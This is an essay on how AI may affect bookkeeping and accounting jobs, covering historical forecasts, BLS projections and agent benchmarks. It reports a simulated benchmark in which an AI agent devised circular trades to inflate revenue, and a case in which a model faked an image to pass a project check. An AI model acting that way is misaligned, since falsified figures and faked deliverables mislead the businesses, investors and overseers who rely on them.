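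Software can also deliberately produce misleading figures. *CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, had six AI agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades to inflate revenue or profit. In a circular trade, Marlow might sell $50,000 of cabinets to another firm and buy them back for the same price. Its revenue rises by $50,000 with no real business done, yet the ledger balances and matches the bank statement. The trades needed the other firm's agreement, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused when it ran that firm. Separation of duties between the companies prevented the trades, but it would have failed if both had been willing.

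Licensing and liability give accountants and auditors a reason to look harder for errors than the checks require. A state board can take away a Certified Public Accountant's licence, and clients, and in some cases investors, can sue an audit firm that signs a careless opinion. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up its licences. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the business. Software can't lose a licence or be sued, although the company that sells it can be sued.

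An accountant who signs is generally responsible for the underlying work, whether a trainee or a program did it, so using AI doesn't remove her liability and may even make it easier to prove. In 1987 the AICPA's guide to expert systems raised concerns about accountants who overruled the program and turned out to be wrong. Today's software records its confidence in each entry, so an accountant who accepts an entry marked as doubtful leaves written evidence that she was warned. Accounting Today's opinion article *The AI revolution in accounting is real* argues that AI acting alone leaves no "traceable chain of accountability", which is a serious defect in auditing, where the record of the work is the evidence. The article recommends software that links each result to a source document and lets a person step in.

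Abaza cites surveys in which 14 per cent of finance chiefs completely trust AI to produce accurate accounting data on its own and 97 per cent consider human oversight critical. Even companies that sell automated bookkeeping leave a role for accountants. Balance, a start-up whose AI agent does the reconciling, classifying and reporting, has accountants review the books and file the tax returns. Digits tells customers that they can choose whether to use an accountant, but suggests that they may want one to validate the version of the accounts that investors, lenders and tax authorities will rely on. Digits also sells to accounting firms, so it has a reason not to describe accountants as unnecessary.

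But the need for a signature protects only the hours spent on review. A practice with 100 clients that spends ten hours a month on each needs 1,000 hours a month. If software does the bookkeeping and an accountant spends two hours reviewing each client's books before she signs, the practice needs 200. An accountant is still responsible for every client, but the practice would need five times as many clients to make up the lost hours. The remaining hours go to accountants, because bookkeeping clerks don't sign audit opinions and most of what they produce needs no signature. Liability limits how short the review can be, since an accountant who spends ten minutes on each client risks losing her licence, but the minimum may be well below two hours for a firm as simple as Marlow.

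Good reviewers mostly learned by doing the work that the software is taking over. The Accounting Today article raises the question of who will develop the judgment to sign an opinion if young accountants only ever supervise machines, and Choi and Xie's results on junior staff suggest that the problem is real. A firm could still have its trainees code invoices by hand, but that work would no longer cover the cost of training them, and a trainee who had learned to spot a bad entry could take that skill to a competitor.

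## How forecasts of office job losses have fared

Since at least the 1960s, forecasters have expected computers to eliminate most office jobs. If bottleneck tasks, missing context and the work of checking output slow automation, forecasters who ignored them should have predicted too many job losses. They did for office work as a whole, but some of the most respected forecasts predicted too few losses for bookkeeping clerks.

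### Office computers in the 1980s

Wassily Leontief won a Nobel prize for mapping how industries buy from one another. In the mid-1980s he and Faye Duchin used the same approach to estimate how computers would affect American jobs by 2000. For each industry, they estimated the labour needed per unit of output as it adopted particular computer technologies, and multiplied that by forecast output. In the scenario with the fastest adoption, clerical workers' share of the workforce fell from about 18 per cent in 1978 to about 11 per cent in 2000.

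Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, reviewed this and similar studies for a federal commission and found "no persuasive evidence" that clerical jobs would decline significantly. Their main objection was that Leontief and Duchin assumed a revolution in office work but took their demand figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which expected none. If computers made office work much cheaper, the price of services such as insurance would fall and people would buy more of them.

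They also broke down the previous decade's growth by cause. The economy added about 4 million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982. About 3 million came from general economic growth, 600,000 from the faster growth of industries that employ many clerks, and at most 450,000 from clerks becoming a larger share of workers within industries. Office machines should have reduced that share, but it rose overall. It fell in finance, which had invested heavily in computers, but there the other two effects outweighed the loss by more than six to one.

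Their review lists the four largest clerical occupations of 1980, which BLS still counts under similar names:

| Jobs, millions | 1980 | 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | just over 4 | 3.5 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Cashiers | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Typists | about 1 | 0.04 |

The 1980 figures count people and the later ones count jobs, so only the large differences mean much.

Leontief and Duchin correctly forecast that the clerical share of jobs would fall, but they expected it to happen much too soon. In 2000 clerical workers were about 14 per cent of the workforce, or 16 per cent if cashiers count as clerks, as they did in the older statistics. In 2024 office and administrative workers held 11.4 per cent of US jobs, almost exactly the share forecast for 2000. Adding cashiers brings the 2024 share to about 13 per cent, so the close match is partly luck.

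Hunt and Hunt were right that the number of clerical jobs would hold up. It was 19 million in 1980 and, on roughly the same definition, about 22 million in 2024. But they also found it "extremely difficult to believe" that clerical jobs could grow much more slowly than other jobs over the next decade. Between 1983 and 2000, clerical employment grew by about 14 per cent, while total employment grew by 34 per cent.

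The Hunts were also wrong about some of the largest occupations. Typists almost disappeared, and bookkeeping clerks declined by nearly a third between 1980 and 2018 on Autor and Thompson's consistent definition. A main reason for the Hunts' optimism was that clerks worked in every part of the economy. Being spread across industries protects an occupation against a slump in one of them, but not against software that all of them can buy.

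Their scepticism came partly from experience. Hunt and Hunt noted in the book version that people had predicted dire job losses from the first office computers in the 1960s, yet clerical employment had kept growing. But the microcomputers of the 1980s were cheap enough for a firm like Marlow Kitchens to buy, unlike the machines of the 1960s.

### A probability for every occupation

The best-known forecast of the 2010s, *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk of automation. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then described every occupation by nine characteristics from O*NET that they thought would be hard for machines, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. They trained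 a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from these characteristics and used it to calculate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.

Bookkeeping clerks received a 98 per cent probability of automation and accountants 94 per cent. The two estimates are close because accountants do little that requires dexterity, artistic talent or caring for others, and the nine characteristics omit most of what distinguishes Marlow's accountant from its bookkeeper, such as knowledge held inside one firm, the cost of checking, and who answers for an error.

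BLS published its own projections for 2010–20 shortly before. It expected 14 per cent more bookkeeping clerks and 16 per cent more accountants.

| Jobs, millions | 2010 | BLS projection for 2020 | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.90 | 2.16 | 1.53 (2025) |
| Accountants | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.58 (2024) |

So BLS was too cautious about accountants and badly wrong about clerks, whose jobs fell by 19 per cent. Frey and Osborne were right that clerks were vulnerable, but gave almost the same warning about an occupation that grew by 30 per cent on this count. (Even the 11 per cent fall between 2014 and 2024 in the household survey is a long way from what 94 per cent suggests to most readers.)

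Frey and Osborne estimated whether machines could do the work, not how many people would be doing it in a given year. They suggested that automation might take "a decade or two", and two decades have not yet passed.

In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a broader check by Michael Handel. He listed occupations that well-known writers on automation had cited as at risk, and compared their growth in 1999–2009, in 2008–18 and in the BLS projections for 2019–29. If the new robots and AI were displacing workers faster than earlier technology had, job losses should have accelerated. He found little sign of a general acceleration.

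Handel also listed factors the forecasts left out. Population growth raises demand for most things, firms give workers new tasks when machines take old ones, and a single job title can cover very different work. Software might replace accountants who mainly prepare tax returns, for instance, and leave the others unaffected. Each of these omissions makes a forecast too pessimistic. But his employment data stop in 2018, before language models could read invoices, and his projections for later years came from BLS, which has a poor record of projecting clerks' employment. So his review, though good evidence about the forecasts of the 2010s, is weak evidence about those of 2026.

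### Do exposure scores predict job losses?

Eloundou and her co-authors replaced the yes-or-no marking of whole jobs with a rating for every task. Accountants looked no safer under this method. When GPT-4 did the rating and tasks that need extra software counted in full, accountants and auditors scored the maximum of 100 per cent. Eloundou and her co-authors did not predict that accountants would lose their jobs, but later writers have often used such scores to rank occupations by risk.

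The economist Gad Levanon tested that use in 2026. He compared two exposure scores with changes in employment between 2023 and 2025 across 29 groups of white-collar occupations. The employment data came from BLS's survey of employers, and he removed the part of each change that came from growth or decline in the occupation's industries. A good measure of displacement would have a clearly negative correlation with job growth. The score from Eloundou and her co-authors had a correlation of +0.05, practically zero. An older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, based on how AI applications relate to the abilities a job requires, had a correlation of +0.28, so the more exposed groups tended to have slightly better job growth.

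Clerical jobs shrank while many professional ones grew. The number of customer service representatives grew by 3.2 per cent a year in 2015–19 but shrank by 4.2 per cent a year in 2023–25, and Levanon reports a similar reversal for bookkeeping clerks. Growth among engineers rose from 1.6 to 2.9 per cent a year. He explains the difference by *codifiability*, how far a job can be reduced to a process that someone can specify and verify. Once software does the codifiable part of a records clerk's job, little remains, whereas a manager still has to make decisions and answer for them.

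Levanon's finding closely matches what the accounting record would suggest, which is a reason to be careful with it. He judged which jobs were codifiable after seeing which had shrunk. General office clerks, an occupation of 2.5 million people, fit the pattern poorly because their numbers barely changed. His analysis covers only about 46 per cent of employment, and he acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of AI from a general slowdown in white-collar hiring. A commenter on his article added that many firms had hired too many office staff during the pandemic.

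The reversal is doubtful for bookkeeping clerks. The household surveys show their numbers falling well before 2019 and staying roughly level since. Levanon's evidence is stronger for customer service, where other counts support it.

BLS now publishes its own ranking of occupations by AI exposure. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five sources. Three estimate what AI could do, including the two that Levanon tested. The other two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. For each source, BLS replaces an occupation's score with its percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower. It then takes the median rank across the three theoretical sources and the median across the two based on use. A program sorts occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories, from low to very high exposure.

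Because the ranks are relative, the categories would stay the same if AI became twice as useful for every occupation. The theoretical scores are also based on AI as it stood in mid-2023 or earlier. BLS warns that all five sources treat an occupation as a bundle of independent parts and ignore bottlenecks and complementarities.

TechInformed, a trade publication, counted 206 occupations in the top category. They include customer service representatives, whose jobs BLS expects to fall by 5 per cent by 2035, and web developers, whose jobs it expects to grow by nearly 4 per cent.

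### How BLS makes its projections

BLS projects that employment of bookkeeping clerks will fall by 85,600 jobs, or 6 per cent, between 2025 and 2035. BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists this as the fifth-largest loss of any occupation, but several smaller occupations are expected to lose a much larger share of their jobs, including payroll clerks (16 per cent) and data entry keyers (26 per cent). Data USA, which republishes BLS projections, gives growth of 5.0 per cent for accountants, against 3.5 per cent for all jobs.

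The Bureau of Labor Statistics has forecast similar job growth for accountants several years running. Its *Occupations with the most job growth* projected 5.8 per cent for 2023–33, and the next round projected 4.6 per cent. In the 2024–34 outlook, its reasoning is that a growing economy and complicated tax rules will keep demand strong, while automating data entry will leave accountants more time for analysis and advice. The Bureau expects clerks to move towards advisory work too, but thinks firms will need fewer of them.

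The projections are so mild because of how BLS makes them. *Employment Projections* (2026) starts with a projected labour force and assumes that nearly everyone who wants a job in 2035 will have one. It then divides the jobs among industries and occupations, mostly by continuing past trends. If AI made every industry 20 per cent more productive, BLS would project 20 per cent more output and the same number of jobs. Its employment assumption rules out a projection of mass unemployment, though the method can still show jobs shifting from clerks to nurses.

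BLS staff adjust the trends for new technology where they find convincing evidence. BLS slides describe how staff used the Felten scores, and later those of Eloundou and her co-authors, to choose which occupations to look into. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) illustrates the process with case studies. The adjustments are deliberately small. In its article on the 2024–34 projections, BLS wrote that technology usually displaces workers more slowly than technologists expect, and that its methods are not designed for rapid change.

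That assumption can already be checked for one large occupation. In the same article, BLS projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall from 2,814,000 in 2024 to 2,660,300 in 2034. Its count for 2025 was 2,666,000, so nearly all of the decline it had expected over ten years happened in about one. BLS now projects a further fall of 141,800 by 2035.

Revisions to the data could explain some of the drop, but the employer survey shows a similar drop. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that customer service jobs fell by 130,180 in the year to May 2025, and that jobs for credit authorizers, checkers and clerks had fallen by 26 per cent since May 2022. BLS expected those credit jobs to fall by 6 per cent between 2024 and 2034.

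This shows that a projection based on past trends can miss a sudden change even when BLS predicts the right direction. It does not mean that bookkeeping clerks will see the same change next, because a customer service call often ends when the customer has an answer, while a bookkeeping mistake can stay in the books for months.

### What employers and AI executives expect

The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, surveys employers instead. Its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* used responses from more than 1,000 companies, with over 14 million workers in total, to estimate that the world would gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030. The occupations with the largest expected losses include accounting, bookkeeping and payroll clerks, as well as accountants and auditors. The Forum and BLS therefore disagree about whether the number of accountants will rise or fall, though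 the Forum's figures cover the world and BLS's cover only the United States.

Employers know things about their offices that task lists leave out. If Marlow's owner were asked whether she would need a bookkeeper in 2030, she might remember who found out about the leaking roof. But she might equally answer from what she had read about AI that week, and researchers couldn't tell which from her answer. Large companies also dominate such surveys, and they have more connected systems than firms like Marlow.

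The starkest forecast came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. US unemployment averaged 4.3 per cent in 2025, but his range runs to 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast. He gave no method that others could check, and his company sells AI. Warning that AI can replace office workers also advertises it to their employers, although an executive who wanted only to reassure the public would not have given that warning.

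Amodei also made the opposing argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that as long as AI is better at only 90 per cent of a job, people will become far more productive at the remaining 10 per cent, which can grow to employ nearly everyone. This is close to Gans and Goldfarb's model and also depends on demand. If each accountant can serve ten times as many clients, employment will hold up only if there are enough clients. The two statements are compatible if he thinks the 90 per cent stage will be short, or that beginners mostly do the tasks in that 90 per cent.

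### What has happened so far

The Budget Lab at Yale measured how fast the mix of occupations in America is changing, using the share of workers who would have to switch jobs to restore an earlier mix. If an office of 100 goes from 60 clerks and 40 accountants to 55 and 45, the index is 5 per cent. In October 2025, the Budget Lab reported that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than it did when computers and the internet spread, and that the change had begun before the release. It found no visible disruption across the economy.

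A measure like that could easily miss changes in one age group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes at each firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

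The Stanford researchers used the exposure scores that Levanon found useless, but the two results are compatible. If firms stop hiring beginners and keep their experienced staff, total employment in an occupation can stay level or even grow while employment among its youngest workers falls. The age pattern also fits Choi and Xie's finding that experienced accountants gained more from the software because they knew when to overrule it.

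Other causes could produce the same pattern. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and software companies, which hire many young people into exposed jobs, cut back. The Stanford team still found the effect after leaving out technology firms. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. It did find some evidence that firms had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations, a change that would not show up in an occupation's unemployment rate.

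The most useful number for accounting would be how many 22- to 25-year-olds firms hire as clerks and junior accountants each year. A drop in this hiring would not show up quickly in total employment. BLS expects 144,100 openings a year for bookkeeping clerks, all of them to replace people who leave. If firms filled only half of them, the occupation would lose about 72,000 jobs a year without any dismissals, nearly as many as BLS expects it to lose in the whole decade.

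### Would the method have predicted the accountants?

Benedict Evans suggests testing any method of predicting which jobs AI will eliminate by applying it to the past and checking whether it would have predicted the growth in the number of accountants.

An index of jobs' exposure to the spreadsheet, drawn up in 1980, would probably have scored accountants as highly exposed, because they spent days recalculating paper spreadsheets. Anyone who took exposure to mean displacement would have expected the number of accountants to fall, but it rose by about half.

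But the test is too easy to pass by accident. Accountants roughly kept their share of the workforce, so a forecaster who ignored technology completely would have passed, despite being badly wrong about clerks. A fair version of Evans's test therefore has to cover both occupations.

Leontief and Duchin correctly forecast that clerical workers would make up a smaller share of employment and professional workers a larger one, although they forecast broad groups and not accountants alone. Autor and Thompson's expertise measure also separates clerks from other occupations, but they developed it when the outcomes were already known, so it hasn't yet been tested as a forecast.

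The forecasts also differ in how they treat the mechanisms that might protect accounting judgment.

| Forecast | Allows for complementarity, context or checking? | Likely effect on predicted job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Leontief and Duchin | Not separately, and it holds demand fixed | Too high, too early |
| Frey and Osborne | Only for dexterity, creativity and social skills | Too high for accountants |
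| Exposure scores read as job losses | No | Too high where one task holds up the rest, too low where customers want no more of the service |
| BLS projections | Indirectly, because past trends include whatever slowed automation before | Too low if AI removes those obstacles |
| World Economic Forum | Only as far as each employer thought about it | Unclear |
| Amodei's warning | No stated method | Depends on how long the last 10 per cent lasts |
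| Levanon's codifiability | Checking and accountability, but not context held inside one firm | Possibly too high for clerks in small firms |

An exposure index that allowed for complementarity but not for limited demand would make clerks look safer than they are.

Levanon has made a forecast that can soon be tested. He expects the next employer surveys to show clerical jobs falling faster. He also expects three occupations that were still growing or roughly level to start shrinking within two to three years: claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators. All three involve detailed procedures but also some judgment about the particular case, so they resemble accounting more than call-centre work does.

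## What would change if AI could do every task

Every past accounting machine left some work for people. Clerks who no longer added columns went on coding invoices, and accountants who no longer recalculated paper spreadsheets tested more plans for their clients. People kept this work because the machines of the time did it poorly. If AI could do every task, this history would be poor evidence about what would happen to accounting workers.

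A ledger program follows the steps its programmers wrote, so it codes an unusual invoice no better in its tenth year at Marlow Kitchens than in its first. This limit applies much less to today's AI, which can look up the firm's past decisions and follow them.

The history also overrepresents jobs that survived automation. Clerks and accountants are still numerous enough to study because their jobs included tasks that computers couldn't do. Typists had almost no such tasks once everyone else in the office had a keyboard, and few typists are left. A bottleneck protects workers only while their job includes a necessary task that needs a person.

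### Restrepo's economy with AGI

Restrepo works out what happens in the long run if no such task remains. In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is:

X = L + Q ÷ α

L is the hours people work, Q is the computing firms devote to the work, and α is the computing needed to match one hour of a person's work. Before AGI, α is infinite for some kinds of work. AGI makes it finite for every kind, though it may still be enormous. He also assumes that the world's computing capacity grows without limit.

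Suppose that approving company accounts were a bottleneck, meaning work that growth depends on, and that only people did it. The number of accountants is limited, so as the rest of the economy grew, each hour of approval would hold up more output. The price of that hour might rise from $40 to $400 and then to $4,000. If $1,000 of computing could do the same work, firms would switch once an accountant's hour cost more than that. Expensive computing can therefore postpone the automation of a bottleneck but can't prevent it.

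He calls everything else *supplementary* work. The economy can grow without more of it, and its price stays within limits, so automating it may never be worth the computing power. His possible examples include the arts, hospitality, judicial work and academic economics. Accounting judgment might belong with them. Deciding whether Marlow's roof work was a repair is much like making a small judicial ruling, and the IRS's thresholds for small sums show that a government can choose to manage with fewer such rulings.

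Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may stay with people. Even if people kept that work, they would not necessarily share in the growth, because no one will pay more for an hour of work than the computing that could replace it costs.

Suppose that 100 units of computing could do everything that people now do, and that every kind of work is a bottleneck. Once AI can do it all, output depends on the total of computing and human work:

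| Units of computing | Output | Paid to workers | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Workers earn the same in every row, while their share of income heads towards zero.

Restrepo also shows that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always set up on their own and produce as they did before, so in a competitive economy employers would have to pay them at least what they could earn that way. But this applies only to total wages, so accountants could lose while others gain. The result also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers also need land or energy, they have to bid against data centres for it.

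Computing power is still scarce. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By that estimate, those computers could imitate 1,000 to 100,000 brains, far fewer than the 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks in the US. But matching payments to a bank statement doesn't take a whole brain, and companies have built many data centres since the estimate.

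### Weak links

Restrepo describes where the economy ends up but gives no dates. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is about how long it takes to get there. Jones and Tonetti apply the O-ring idea to a whole economy, treating production as a chain of tasks in which the weak links limit output however good the others become.

Suppose Marlow's accountant does a month-end close in ten one-hour steps, and software then takes over some of them, instantly and for free.

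| Steps automated | Her hours per close | Closes she can do in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | No limit from her time |

Automating half the steps in an accountant's work only doubles what she can do, and most of the gain comes from automating the last few. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise expects faster growth only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

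*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation. The gain comes from moving tasks to machines, whose productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy still grows at about 2 per cent a year.

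The paper's forecasts vary widely with its assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an early version in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) thinks even that is too slow and expects at least 30 per cent, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier. The main dispute is over how soon AI will automate the last weak links.

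Three million accounting jobs could disappear even if economists are right that AI will barely change economic growth. If unlimited free software would be worth only 2 per cent of GDP, then by the same reasoning unlimited free accounting would be worth even less. At median pay, US clerks and accountants earn roughly $210 billion a year, about 0.7 per cent of GDP.

### From single tasks to whole projects

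*GDPval*, a test from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations. According to Epoch AI, an expert ranks two deliverables, one from an AI model and one from a professional, without knowing which is which. In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6 per cent of tasks, a figure that TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives as a win rate. By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5.

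The *Remote Labor Index* uses whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Its 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and nearly $600 each on average, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's result is at least as good as the one the client paid for. GPT-5.5 met this standard on 6.3 per cent of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the gap between 85 and 6 per cent comes from the kind of work, since the index includes tasks such as animating advertisements, which most accountants never do.

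*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on projects that professionals in 55 fields had already completed, many of which had taken them days or weeks. On the hardest tier, the systems fully passed fewer than 1 per cent of projects on average.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (late 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
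| Agents' Last Exam, as OpenAI reports it | 53.6% (July 2026) | 59.3% (September 2026) |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% (July 2026) | 41.4% (September 2026) |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's launch announcements, *GPT-5.6* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's scores on Agents' Last Exam probably include partial credit, because the company reports 46.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, while Sun and colleagues found that this model passed fewer than half of even the easiest tasks and under a tenth of the hardest.

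OpenAI didn't repeat the GDPval comparison with professionals in either announcement. A successor test, GDPval-AA, compares models only with one another, so it can't show how far they have passed people. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on it in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, warn that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job. In both benchmarks, someone has already worked out what the client wants and gathered the files, which is much of the bookkeeper's work in the Marlow roof case.

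The share of whole projects that AI completes to a professional standard rose sixfold in under eight months. The success rate didn't fall as projects got longer. Current models can finish in minutes some work that takes people hours, such as digital art, but they fail at some quick tasks, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music. A firm therefore can't assume that its longest projects will be the last to be automated.

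### What would remove each obstacle

An agent that stayed with one firm and remembered what it learned would gain much of the context that agents now lack. Learning on the job remains unsolved, but researchers can now test it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one professional role, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Later assignments depend on details from earlier ones, such as a user's preferences or a file the agent made. Agents can keep notes, but their weights don't change.

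The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments, even though it got feedback and a second try after each failure. It passed all five assignments in 23.3 per cent of tasks and averaged fewer than two in the rest. Most failures came early, before a long memory could have mattered much, so lack of ability was probably a bigger problem than forgetting.

Developers are also working on memory. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can keep notes during long jobs and search its earlier work for details the notes left out. OpenAI says it can also ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but wait for a reply before making a high-impact decision. If it works as described, such an agent could ask Marlow's owner about the bucket and work on the fuel bills in the meantime.

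Checking work is harder to hand over to AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its pass rate matched that of human evaluators on older models. On newer models its pass rate was far too high. It accepted 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3 per cent, so people rejected at least 55 per cent of the projects it accepted.

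In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to render from its own 3D model. Opening the 3D file would have revealed this, but current AI is bad at operating that kind of software, both when doing the work and when judging it. The accounting equivalent is a checker that reads the finished report without opening the building survey.

The same researchers found that a separate AI critic did improve the work when it sent faults back for revision. AI can therefore help correct other AI's work before anyone can trust it to certify the result. Using models from different developers should reduce shared errors. Human checkers share errors too. Two accountants trained at the same firm may misread "roof works" in the same way.

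*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in reply to Restrepo, that human verification is the real limit on growth, so people will keep the work of setting goals, checking results and accepting liability. People will keep the checking only while they do it better than machines, or while the law or customers require a person. Under Restrepo's definition of AGI, computing can do the checking too, so people would keep it only where the law or customers require them to do it.

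The cost of reorganising work around AI might matter least to new firms. Marlow bought its software piece by piece to fit around its existing bookkeeper. A new kitchen firm could start without a bookkeeper. Its ordering software could require every builder to state what the job was for and attach photographs before the firm paid, so nobody would have to reconstruct the facts in April. Bank of America similarly recorded information in advance when it printed account numbers on its cheques.

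A new accounting practice could do this for its clients. An old practice that spends ten hours a month on each client at $40 an hour has to charge $400. A new one that spends two hours on review and $20 on software has costs of $100 and could charge $200. If clients moved to the new practice, it wouldn't matter much how slowly the old one reorganised.

Memory, the skill of an AI checker and most of the design of such a firm are technical problems, but progress in AI doesn't settle questions of trust or law. An owner's decision to let software read her messages depends on trust, and a bank's willingness to lend against accounts that no person has read depends on both trust and law. Forecasters often leave law out. For example, *GATE* (2025), a model that projects the economic effects of AI, did not include rules that might stop firms from automating the work of lawyers and judges.

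### A delay or a lasting limit?

Slow reorganisation only delays the loss of work, but a long delay could spare many people. If 8 per cent of bookkeeping clerks' remaining work moved to software each year, half of it would be gone in a little over eight years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that more than 9 per cent of clerks will leave the occupation each year, so firms could absorb the whole loss by not replacing them. If 30 per cent moved each year, half the work would be gone in two years, and most of the clerks affected would lose jobs they had meant to keep. Many clerks are over 50, so a good share of them would reach retirement within ten years.

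Human accountability could last longer, because legislators can require a person's signature however good AI becomes. But that requirement protects only the hours spent on review, and legislators can repeal it. Restrepo thinks that people will give up their preference for a human once the alternative is good enough. He doubts, for example, that parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Likewise, a lender that now relies on an auditor's sample of transactions might prefer software that had examined all of them.

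The most popular reply is that AI will create new demand, and the evidence from freelancing is mixed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours on projects that involve AI. Both companies have an interest in that result. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by about 7 per cent in the categories most exposed to AI. Education, work history and client ratings also became less predictive of who got hired, while the hourly rate became more predictive. The two findings are compatible if AI creates new projects while lowering the price of old ones.

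In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, new tasks raise labour's share of income because people are assumed to be better at them than machines. That assumption would no longer hold if AI could do every task. People would do new work only where they cost less than the computing needed to do it, or where customers wanted a person.

Scarcity of computing could also set a lasting limit on automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human work can persist if computing capacity stops growing, or if machines can never do some essential physical task. Accounting has few physical tasks, and someone who isn't an accountant can do those, such as counting stock or inspecting a roof, with a phone.

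### When the last task goes

Restrepo describes two ways of reaching AGI, with very different outcomes for Marlow's accountant. Suppose software has taken over everything except her hardest decisions, and her pay has risen from $40 to $90 an hour because so much other work depends on those decisions.

In the gradual version, AI can already make the decisions, but the computing costs $200 an hour. Her pay stays the same until that cost drops to $90, then falls with it, perhaps over years, to a long-run level of, say, $15. She can see the change coming and has time to retrain or retire.

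In the abrupt version, computing is already cheap but AI can't make the decisions. Then a new model can make them for $15 an hour, so nobody has a reason to pay her more than that. Her pay drops from $90 to $15 at once, because she has no other task to move to. There was a similar drop in the five-task example in the discussion of O-ring complementarity, where the worker was most valuable shortly before the firm could do without her.

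Accounting currently looks closer to the abrupt version. On more than half of Benchek and colleagues' month-end tasks, no model ever got everything right, so the main limit there seems to be ability rather than price. A forecaster who looked at accounting the year before a model could do those tasks would find high pay, steady employment and several decades in which software had never managed to make these decisions.
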